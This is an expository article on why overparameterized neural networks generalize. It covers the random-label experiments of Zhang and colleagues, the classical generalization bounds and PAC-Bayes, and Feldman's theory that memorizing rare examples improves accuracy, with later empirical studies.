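Successful neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, yet they do well on new cases. Statistical theory traditionally held that models too large for their training data risk memorizing it, so researchers usually credited the networks' success to either their design or the techniques that restrain them during training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, tested both explanations by replacing the labels of standard image collections with random ones and training the same networks again. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

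### The randomization test

Statisticians have long used randomization tests, in which they scramble part of the data to destroy any real relationship and see which results remain. If images are labeled at random, so that a picture of a dog may be labeled "airplane", there is no rule to discover. One would expect training to fail, or at least to slow down a lot.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plainer networks with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. The training method was stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few examples and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction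 that reduces the error on them. They prepared the data in six ways:

- *True labels.* The original data, unchanged.
- *Partly corrupted labels.* Each image has a probability p of getting a random class in place of its label.
- *Random labels.* Every image gets a random class.
- *Shuffled pixels.* One random rearrangement of the pixels applies to all images, in both the training and the test set. The pictures look like static, but the relationship between pixels and labels is still there to learn.
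- *Random pixels.* Each image gets its own rearrangement, which preserves little more than its overall mix of pixel values.
- *Gaussian noise.* Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original images replace the pixels.

Inception fitted all six versions of the training set with the same settings. With random labels, the training error took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. Inception fitted random pixels and Gaussian noise faster than random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arbitrary labels are easier to attach to noise images because these images differ more from one another than photographs of similar objects do.

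These are the CIFAR-10 results without any regularization (accuracy in percent):

| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
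| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception has about 33 parameters for every training image. Under the same training procedure, its generalization gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception fitted 95.20 percent of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy was 0.11 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

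The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of label corruption, including the wrong labels. Test error rose steadily with the level of corruption until it reached 90 percent, the error rate of random guessing. The networks were therefore still using whatever real pattern remained in the labels while memorizing the rest.

### Why the standard bounds became uninformative

Much work in learning theory had aimed to bound the generalization gap without a test set. The classical bounds loosen as the family of possible models becomes more flexible, and theorists measure that flexibility in several ways.

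The *VC dimension* of a family of yes-or-no classifiers, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible labelling. Straight lines in a plane can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but there are no four points that they can divide in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. The bound on the gap grows roughly like the square root of the VC dimension divided by n, the number of training examples. If a network can fit any labels on all n training images, its VC dimension is at least n and the bound allows a gap of 100 points. Zhang and colleagues did not try every labelling, so their experiments don't strictly prove that the networks can do this. But a family that could fit only a small share of labellings would be very unlikely to fit one drawn at random.

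*Rademacher complexity* measures a similar ability on the actual training inputs. Flip a coin for each input xᵢ to get a value σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the classifier h in the family H whose answers (also +1 or −1) match the flips best, and average the result over all possible flips:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ].

With 50,000 inputs, Rad(H) is about 0.004 for a family that contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no", and 1 for a family that can match any flips. With high probability, the population error is at most the training error plus Rad(H) plus a small sampling term. If Rad(H) is close to 1, the bound is uninformative, because it only limits the error to about 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the definition of Rad(H) closely resembles their experiment, except that they used more than two classes.

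*Uniform stability* is a property of the training procedure. A procedure is β-stable if, whatever the data, replacing one training example never changes the finished model's loss on any case by more than β. Its expected generalization gap is then at most β. But "whatever the data" includes random labels, for which the gap was 0.9, so β must be about 0.9 or more, and the bound is useless for true labels too. Hardt and Recht, who co-wrote the study, had recently used uniform stability with Yoram Singer to derive a bound for stochastic gradient descent. In the new study, they and their co-authors describe that bound as rather pessimistic because it allows only a few passes through the data. Weaker forms of stability take the labels into account, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap itself, and theorists have found it hard to use.

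All three measures ignore the actual labels, so they have the same value for a network that learns and a network that can only memorize. In an updated version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) concluded that no measure can be a good measure of generalization if it comes out the same on natural and randomized data.

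### Regularizers on and off

*Regularization* steers training toward simpler models. Zhang and colleagues examined three regularization techniques. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as random crops or copies with changed brightness. Weight decay penalizes large parameter values, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

On CIFAR-10, Inception had a test accuracy of 89.05 percent with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75 percent with neither. AlexNet fell from 81.22 to 76.07 percent, and for the MLPs, weight decay changed accuracy by at most one point. Inception without regularization still did better than any regularized version of the other networks, so the choice of network mattered more than regularization.

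The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84 percent with all three techniques, 72.95 percent with data augmentation alone and 59.80 percent with none. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that even 59.80 percent is far above chance, and they conclude that regularizers are unlikely to be the fundamental reason networks generalize. That is a fair answer to the theoretical question, but regularizers still matter in practice, since turning them off nearly doubled the error rate, from 22 to 40 percent.

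Regularizers also did not reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay, Inception and the larger MLP still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet did not. With data augmentation, Inception fitted more than 99 percent of those labels after the researchers changed one training setting and trained it longer. With both dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fitted 91 percent of its random labels.

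Early stopping brought no benefit on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet without regularizers, test accuracy peaked at 63.16 percent during training, then fell to 59.80 percent. Zhang and colleagues call the difference only a potential gain, because confirming it would take a separate test set.

### Fitting any labels with 2n + d weights

Even a shallow network of modest size can memorize its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any n distinct points in d dimensions and any n target values, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights outputs exactly those values. In their version of CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 2,352 (28 × 28 pixels in three colors), so 102,352 weights are enough. Inception has 16 times as many. An earlier construction by other researchers needed on the order of d·n weights, or more than 100 million for CIFAR-10.

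The network consists of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For an input z, it computes

c(z) = w₁·max{⟨a, z⟩ − b₁, 0} + … + wₙ·max{⟨a, z⟩ − bₙ, 0},

where ⟨a, z⟩ is the sum of the coordinates of z, each multiplied by one of the d weights in a. The thresholds b₁, …, bₙ and the output weights w₁, …, wₙ make up the other 2n. The proof finds suitable values in four steps:

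1. Choose a so that the points z₁, …, zₙ all have different values xᵢ = ⟨a, zᵢ⟩. Almost any a will do, because two points share a value only if a is perpendicular to the line between them, and a finite number of such conditions cannot rule out every a. Number the points so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Put one threshold just below each value, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ.
3. Point i now lies above the first i thresholds and below all the others, so only the first i units contribute to its output, which is w₁(xᵢ − b₁) + … + wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).
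4. Solve for the output weights in order. The output for the first point depends only on w₁, so choose w₁ to match its target. The output for the second point also depends on w₂, and so on. Each new weight is multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, so exactly one value of it gives the correct output.

For three points with values 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and targets 1, 0 and 1, the output weights are 2, −6 and 10. If the third target is 0 instead, only the last weight changes, from 10 to 8. Both networks fit their training data perfectly, but at a new point with the value 4 they output 7 and 4, which are useless predictions when all the targets were 0 or 1.

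The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so the experiments were needed to show that ordinary training can find a memorizing solution. Even much simpler models can fit every training label and still do well on new data. If a linear model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights will usually fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero reaches a particular one. Each update adds a multiple of a training example to the weights, so the result is a combination of training examples, and only one such combination fits all the labels. Of all the solutions that fit, it also has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

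Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method, which applies the same idea to transformed inputs, to fit all the MNIST training labels exactly. The test error was only 1.2 percent, and regularization did not improve it. This suggested that training itself favors simple solutions, but the norm of the solution predicted test error poorly. When the researchers preprocessed the digits with a standard set of image filters, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell by half.

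### What the test set revealed

These results do not count against held-out testing, because a single evaluation was enough to distinguish the networks trained on random labels from one trained on the true labels. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10 percent with random labels and 86 percent with true labels, and the margin of error with 10,000 test images is 1.4 points. Training accuracy could not distinguish them because Inception reached 100 percent in both cases, and neither could network size, which was the same. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, conclude from the study that a network's training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about its test performance.

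However, a good test score does not show what a model has learned. As more training labels were corrupted, Inception's test error rose steadily from 14 to 90 percent. At some level of corruption, its test accuracy must have been about 52 percent, the same as that of the larger MLP trained on true labels. At that level, Inception would have memorized thousands of false labels, while the MLP had none to memorize. Later work argued that memorizing helps with rare cases.

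### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorize random labels does not necessarily memorize real ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorization as the behavior of networks trained on noise, and compared it with training on real data. In one experiment, they trained an MLP 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real images, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong across runs, which suggests that it quickly learned simple patterns that covered the easy ones. With noise in place of the images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Adding training examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, because real images share some patterns, while the network has to memorize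 each noise image separately.

Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Their decision boundaries also became more complicated, and changes too small to notice could alter the predicted class for a growing share of validation images. The networks had learned the general patterns first and memorized the noise afterward. This probably explains why early stopping can help a great deal when labels are unreliable but did not help Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with its original labels.

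Arpit and colleagues also found that regularizers, dropout in particular, can greatly slow the fitting of random labels with little or no loss of accuracy on real data. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that networks can fit pure noise and that traditional theory doesn't explain why networks succeed. But they conclude that how much a network memorizes depends on the data as well as on the network and the training procedure. Their experiments used small images and mostly small networks. They acknowledge that it is still unclear why networks that can memorize find general solutions instead.

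The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that later studies support this order. It explains that examples with a shared pattern push the parameters in the same direction, while the pushes from wrongly labelled examples largely cancel out. Unusual examples with correct labels also give conflicting signals, according to the survey, so networks cannot learn them effectively early in training. If training stops at the best average validation accuracy, the network may therefore have avoided fitting many wrong labels but also have learned little from rare examples.

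### Whether existing theory explains the results

Zhang and colleagues argued at the end of their 2017 paper that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous networks are simple. Their 2021 update reports that theorists had since derived tighter bounds, studied how training itself favors certain solutions, and described "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. The update still describes a full mathematical account as a challenge. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a forum post written about ten years after the study, says that the study "arguably killed classical deep learning theory", then calls this a bit of an exaggeration.

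Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail because they penalize a family for containing models that fit noise, even if training on real data would never select one. He recommends a very flexible family with a preference for simple members. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of each term, which fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that is not a neural network, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. It fits all the training labels, and its test accuracy declines steadily as the corruption increases.

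The formal version of this argument modifies the formula for K models fixed in advance, which divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the models. An analyst can also divide it unequally by giving each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

R(h) ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

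Only the weight of the model that training selects now matters, not the number of models. If a model's weight halves with each additional bit needed to describe it, a network that has a low training error and compresses into a small enough file also has a low population error.

This bound passes the randomization test. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images. The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so the models that fit a random labelling have a combined weight of at most 10^(−50,000) on average. For such a model, ln(1/P(h)) is typically at least about 115,000, which makes the square-root term in the bound at least about 1.07. The bound on the error is therefore above 100 percent, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing general.

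For true labels, Wilson cites a bound that Lotfi and colleagues calculated in 2022. With at least 95 percent confidence, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. Under the simple formula above, a network would have to fit into about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, to get a bound that low, even if it made no training errors. Lotfi and colleagues used *PAC-Bayes*, a related method that bounds the average error of a distribution of models. It can require fewer bits because it doesn't have to specify one model exactly.

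The 2017 experiments rule out theories based on training data only if those theories ignore what the network learned. But these bounds don't explain why training on real data produces a network that compresses so well. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, 2025) make a similar point, published in the same month, about the weights, known in this field as the prior. They prove that, for a wide range of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over models with high and low training error. A good bound is possible only if the prior put enough weight on good models from the start, and the bound does not explain why it did. They also observe that researchers often get tight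 bounds by fitting the prior to one part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest. The result is usually close to that of training on the first part and using the rest as an ordinary test set. In such cases, they consider PAC-Bayes a needlessly complicated way to run a held-out test.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) made small changes to training that hardly affected a network's test error, and found that many popular measures of generalization did not stay stable. (This is Shuofeng Zhang, not the Chiyuan Zhang of the 2017 study.) For one network trained on pictures of clothing, a measure based on the size of the weights dropped from a starting value of about 100,000 to values near 0.1 when they changed only the rule for updating the weights. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable but had nearly the same value for MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder.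 Several measures of this kind barely respond to corrupted labels, so they fail the test that Wilson says PAC-Bayes passes. Zhang and Louis also criticize the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which they call the tightest available.

However, one PAC-Bayes bound did well in their experiments. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, a quantity Wilson also relies on. The bound increased with label corruption and ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty. But it does not account for how the network was trained, so it cannot reflect the features the network learns during training. The evidence therefore supports Wilson's claim that some existing theory can distinguish learning from memorizing, but it does not yet show that this theory explains how trained networks generalize.

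A test set is still the simpler tool for someone who only needs a network's error rate, since it requires no prior or compression. Bounds from training data are also no more informative than a test set about rare cases, because they limit the same average error that a test set estimates.

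## Memorization of rare examples, from 2019

The random-label experiments showed that large networks can memorize, but not why memorizing would be useful on real data. Image and text classifiers often fit 95 to 100 percent of their training examples while scoring only 50 to 80 percent on test data. The examples they fit include wrongly labeled ones and pictures with no recognizable features of their class. The most accurate networks fit such examples even though standard theory recommends enough regularization to prevent it. Some theorists had proved that fitting every training example can be harmless, but methods that fit less did at least as well on the problems they studied, so the proofs gave no reason to prefer memorizing.

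In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner's main difficulty is too little data on rare cases, rather than noise in the labels. If rare cases together make up enough of the data, a learner has to memorize them to get close to the lowest achievable error.

### Useful examples and outliers

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subgroups, or kinds of case. Photographs labeled "bird", for instance, show different species in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and most are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. Such data is said to have a long tail. In this model, all cases of one kind have the same label. The learner has rough counts of the common and rare kinds, but no information about which kinds are which. It may also be unable to predict the label of a kind it has never seen.

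A training set of n examples will contain some kinds many times, some exactly once and some not at all. Kinds with many examples need no memorization, because the learner can infer the label from the other examples even if one of them is wrong. For a kind with no examples, the learner can only guess. The difficult choice is whether to memorize the label of a kind with a single example. If such a kind makes up about one in n of all cases, learning its label improves accuracy by up to 1/n. If it is so rare that it will practically never occur again, learning its label gains nothing. Feldman calls the two types "atypical" and "outlier", and the learner cannot tell from a single example which type it has.

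He illustrates this with an extreme mixture, shown here for 50,000 training examples and two equally likely labels. Half of all cases come from 25,000 kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half come from 1.25 billion kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. About 34,200 training examples will then be the only ones of their kind, including about 9,200 atypical examples from the first group and about 25,000 outliers from the second. If a learner fits all 34,200, almost three quarters of that effort is wasted. If it fits none of them, it has to guess on 9,200 kinds that make up 18 percent of future cases, which raises its error by about nine percentage points. Only a learner that knew the true frequencies could safely skip the outliers.

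### The cost of an unfitted example

The general result depends on how common a kind is likely to be, given that it appeared once. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability n·α·(1 − α)^(n−1). Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency of a once-seen kind:

τ₁ = E[ α²·(1 − α)^(n−1) ] / E[ α·(1 − α)^(n−1) ],

where E averages over the frequencies that a kind might have. If a model gets a once-seen example wrong, it also gets the rest of that kind wrong, so each such mistake adds τ₁ to its expected error. Feldman's lower bound follows by adding these mistakes up:

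expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong).

The lowest achievable error, that of the best possible learner, may be far from zero because no learner has the labels for kinds missing from its training data. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

Feldman's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Leaving one of them unfitted adds at least about 0.47/n to the error, or one future case in 106,000, before allowing for correct guesses. That is about five times the frequency of the rarest kind, 0.09/n, because a kind that appeared once is probably not among the very rarest. With ten equally common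 classes, a model that ignores these examples will still guess one in ten correctly, so ignoring them adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to the error. This raises it from about 15 percent, the lowest any learner could achieve, to about 22 percent. With two classes, guessing works better, and ignoring them adds 4 points to a lowest possible error of 8.5 percent.

Ignoring examples seen only once adds substantial error only if enough kinds have frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that if all kinds are either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring once-seen examples adds almost no error, however many of them there are. He also extends the bound to noisy labels by multiplying the error added by each unfitted example by the difference between the probability that its recorded label is correct and the probability of the next most likely label. When labeling errors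 are infrequent, a learner should therefore fit the labels of once-seen examples, which means it will memorize some wrong labels.

The classical bounds on the generalization gap have to hold even if every example seen only once is an outlier. An engineer who used them to decide how much a model should memorize would therefore fit none of these examples.

### A definition of label memorization

To connect fitting with memorizing, Feldman needed a precise definition. Let A be a training procedure, S a training set and (xᵢ, yᵢ) one of its examples. The *label memorization* of that example is

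mem(A, S, i) = P[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S ] − P[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i ].

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the network's starting values. An ordinary picture of a cat has a value near 0, because the network would recognize it without having trained on it. A cat labeled "truck" has a value near 1 if the network fits the label, because nothing else in the data suggests "truck". When an example appears only once and its label can't be predicted from the rest of the data, the network can fit it only by memorizing it.

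Averaged over a training set, the first probability is the training accuracy, and the second is the accuracy on an example the model did not train on, which a held-out test estimates. The expected average memorization therefore equals the expected generalization gap, except that the held-out models train on n − 1 examples instead of n, which makes a negligible difference in practice. For the Inception network in the random-label study, this gives an average memorization on CIFAR-10 of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.9 with random ones.

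In Feldman's model, a large gap between training and test error can accompany the lowest achievable test error. In *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) consider it outdated to define memorization as overfitting. They use "overfitting" to mean that performance on new data gets worse as training continues, whereas memorizing particular examples can improve that performance. They also point out that the gap is an average, so it cannot show which examples were memorized.

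### Measuring memorization in image collections

Computing memorization directly from its definition would mean retraining a network many times without each example, or millions of training runs for a collection of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer runs by training each network on a random 70 percent of the training set. For any given image, about 70 percent of the networks had trained on it and 30 percent had not, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorization. Every run contributes to the estimate for every image, so 2,000 runs were enough for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The estimates describe networks trained on 70 percent of the data, which were trained on fewer examples of each rare kind than a network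 given the full set.

On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Images with values near 1 were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled examples. When Feldman and Zhang removed the images with values of at least 0.3 and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed a random set of the same size.

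A difference of 0.8 points is modest, but the comparison understates the value of memorized examples. About a third of the random set would also have been memorized images, and some images in the memorized set were mislabeled, so removing them could do little harm. But the comparison doesn't test Feldman's explanation very closely, because examples could be useful for many reasons.

The theory makes a more specific prediction. If a memorized image is the only training example of its kind, removing it should hurt accuracy on test images of that kind and hardly any others. To check this, Feldman and Zhang defined the *influence* of a training image on a test image as the drop in accuracy on the test image when the training image is missing, and estimated it from the same networks. They then looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization of at least 0.25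 and an influence of at least 0.15:

| Collection | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test images depended this strongly on a single training image. MNIST has few such pairs of training and test images because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

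Picking pairs by noisy estimates favors pairs that scored high by chance, so Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 search with a second set of networks. About 82 percent of the pairs in each search also appeared in the other. They then removed every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and trained 100 new networks. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. This is much stronger evidence than the ImageNet removal because almost all of the lost accuracy was on the images where the theory predicted it.

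The pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates. A network that labels a test image correctly because it memorized a nearly identical training image has not learned much about a rare kind of object. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and in most of those the images look very similar without coming from the same series.

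Different network designs with similar accuracy memorized largely the same images. Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorization happens in a network's last layer, which turns its internal description of an image into a class. They kept the description from a fully trained network and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then had a memorization value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, so most of the memorization must be in the earlier layers. Researchers still disagree about where memorization happens, according to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), which cites other evidence for the last layers.

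### Reviews, sentence pairs and questions

Feldman and Zhang judged by eye whether memorized images were atypical. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, measured this for text, using film reviews in which people had marked individual phrases as positive or negative. Positive phrases made up 23 percent of the average negative review, but 36 percent in the most memorized tenth of negative reviews and 15 percent in the least memorized tenth. In positive reviews, they made up 86 percent on average, 74 percent in the most memorized tenth and 95 percent in the least memorized tenth. One highly memorized negative review praises the actors for strong performances before faulting their lack of depth.

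Zheng and Jiang also studied deciding whether one sentence follows from another and sorting questions by topic. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples reduced test accuracy much more than removing random ones. To measure memorization, they used influence functions instead of retraining networks. These functions estimate mathematically how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly less. Usynin and colleagues prefer retraining where there is enough computing power, because several studies found that influence functions agree poorly with the actual effect of removing an example from a deep network's training set. The removal experiments are more convincing than the scores for individual examples, because the experiments measure accuracy after retraining.

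The survey *Memorization in deep learning* describes an experiment in which researchers removed neurons associated with memorization from trained networks. The networks could no longer classify the noisy training examples, and they also did worse on new data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another measure of memorization, based on a network's accuracy at predicting random labels, and compares it with the estimates of Feldman and Zhang.

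### Rare kinds in a random split

A random split leaves it to chance whether examples of a rare kind end up in the training set or the test set. Suppose a collection of 60,000 images contains two of some kind, and an engineer randomly sets aside 10,000 images for testing. In about 69 percent of splits, both images are in the training set, so the test doesn't measure performance on that kind. In 28 percent, one image is in each set, and the test shows whether one training example was enough. In the remaining 3 percent, both are in the test set, and the model is tested on them without having trained on any example of that kind. The same training procedure may therefore pass or fail on a rare image depending on whether a similar one was in the training set.

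In Feldman's Zipf example, with 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test cases, about 800 test cases would belong to kinds with exactly one training example, and about 1,700 to kinds with none. All of these cases appear in the test set in the right proportion, so the test score remains a sound estimate of average error. The 1,700 cases are also a large enough sample to estimate the error on unseen kinds as a whole fairly precisely.

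The test can't measure the error on a particular kind of case that it doesn't contain. In the same example, about 36,000 of the 50,000 kinds would appear in neither set, and together they would make up about 16 percent of future cases. If one of them became common after the model was in use, the earlier score would provide no direct evidence about the model's error on it. The kinds may not match any category that people have named, so an engineer may not know what is missing, and audits of named groups can check only those that somebody thought to label.

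### Assumptions behind the model

The same photograph rarely appears twice, so memorizing one helps only if it also affects predictions on similar photographs. Feldman therefore assumes that a model's prediction on a training example is related to its predictions on other examples of the same kind, which he calls *coupling*. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, coupling is perfect if all examples of a kind are closer to one another than to examples of any other kind. He also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when the data have many dimensions and the kinds are different enough. He argues only by analogy for deep networks, whose last layers behave somewhat like both of these classifiers. The lower bound shrinks in proportion as coupling weakens.

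The pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are evidence of coupling in real networks. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) examines the related question of whether networks trained independently on random labels agree about new images. They would agree, for instance, if each gave a new image the label of the closest training image by some measure of distance, so that even meaningless labels spread to similar images in a regular way.

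The numbers in the Zipf example also hold only if nothing else in the data helps predict the label of a kind seen only once. Real kinds often share features. A network that has seen many birds will probably recognize an unfamiliar species as a bird, and then it has nothing to memorize. The 7 points are the loss in a deliberately difficult problem, not an estimate for any real collection. Feldman's bound allows for partly predictable labels, but the loss then depends on how predictable they are, which is hard to measure.

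Whether noisy labels need to be memorized is more controversial. Feldman's abstract states that "even labels of outliers and noisy labels need to be memorized", but his theorem requires the recorded label of an example seen once to be the most likely one. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023), which studies the theory for kinds of example that form bell-shaped clusters, concludes that memorizing rare noisy examples is not necessary for the lowest error. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Li, Luo and colleagues object that current theory and practice do not properly separate valid but unusual examples, which are useful to memorize, from errors, which can be harmful to memorize. Feldman would reply that a learner with one example and no other information cannot separate them. That answers the criticism for his model, but engineers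 often have other information, such as a second opinion on the label.

Arpit and colleagues found that using regularizers to limit memorization reduced accuracy on real data only slightly. This need not contradict the theory, because almost all of the regularized networks must still have memorized many real labels. Feldman points out that they fitted their real training data nearly perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78 percent. Only two of the techniques kept training accuracy down to about 97 percent, and with these two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also did worse on the test set.

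### Privacy training and compression

If memorization helps with rare cases, preventing it should reduce accuracy most on those cases. Differential privacy, the technique behind Thresholdout, also limits memorization when used in training, because it restricts how much any single example can affect the model. For a privacy parameter ε, the memorization of any label is at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.11 when ε = 0.1. Feldman cites experiments in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. He expects better methods to close part of this gap, but some of it is unavoidable if the data have a long tail.

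Limiting memorization can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. Feldman calculates the effect of a memorization limit of 0.5 on two groups, each with ten classes and 5,000 kinds whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. The larger group has 50,000 training examples and the smaller one has 10,000. Accuracy falls by about 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one, because the smaller group has more kinds with only one or a few examples. On a test set with the same mix of groups, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.8 points. More varied groups also lose more accuracy. A group with 50,000 examples loses about 3.1 points if it has 25,000 kinds instead of 5,000.

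Other researchers have observed this pattern in experiments with differential privacy, where, according to Feldman, accuracy fell more for groups with less data. He reports similar results for model compression, in which engineers shrink a trained network to save memory or computing time. In both cases, the additional errors were most common on atypical examples. A compressed network that scores almost as well as the original may therefore perform much worse on rare cases.

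As one remedy, Feldman suggests regularizing or compressing less for the groups that would lose the most accuracy. Weakening privacy for a small group would also improve its accuracy, but would leave its members' data less protected. Li and colleagues add that privacy methods meant to suppress noise also discard the atypical examples needed to treat small groups fairly. They also note that memorizing atypical examples can make a model easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input.

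### Rare features in new combinations

Feldman's theory explains how memorizing one example helps with similar cases. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) examines whether memorization can also help with cases that are unlike any training example but combine several rare features the model saw separately.

The theoretical model is linear. Each example contains a few of a large number of possible features, and its target value is the sum of their contributions, possibly with noise. The model can learn the common features from many examples. If an example contains one rare feature and the rest are common, subtracting the known contributions leaves the contribution of the rare feature, so one example is enough to learn it. When rare features are infrequent enough, most examples contain at most one of them, and the model can recover nearly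 all the rare features in the training set. It can then predict the target for any combination of these features by adding their contributions. With noisy targets, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of rare features in the combination.

Zhou and colleagues trained neural networks to add up the labels of three images, most of them MNIST digits. They also included ten handwritten characters from another collection, Omniglot, gave each a label from 0 to 9, and showed each one only once during training. Each test example contained two of these characters, a combination that never occurred in training. One network processed each image separately and added up the results. When it memorized the training data, its test loss was 0.18. Strong weight decay raised its training loss only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but raised its test loss to 2.87.

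Memorization alone wasn't enough. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer also fitted the training data closely, but its test loss was about 23 with or without weight decay. Weight decay also changes more than whether a network fits its rarest examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. The test reused the exact Omniglot images from training, so it shows that networks can recombine memorized images but not that they would recognize new drawings of the same characters.

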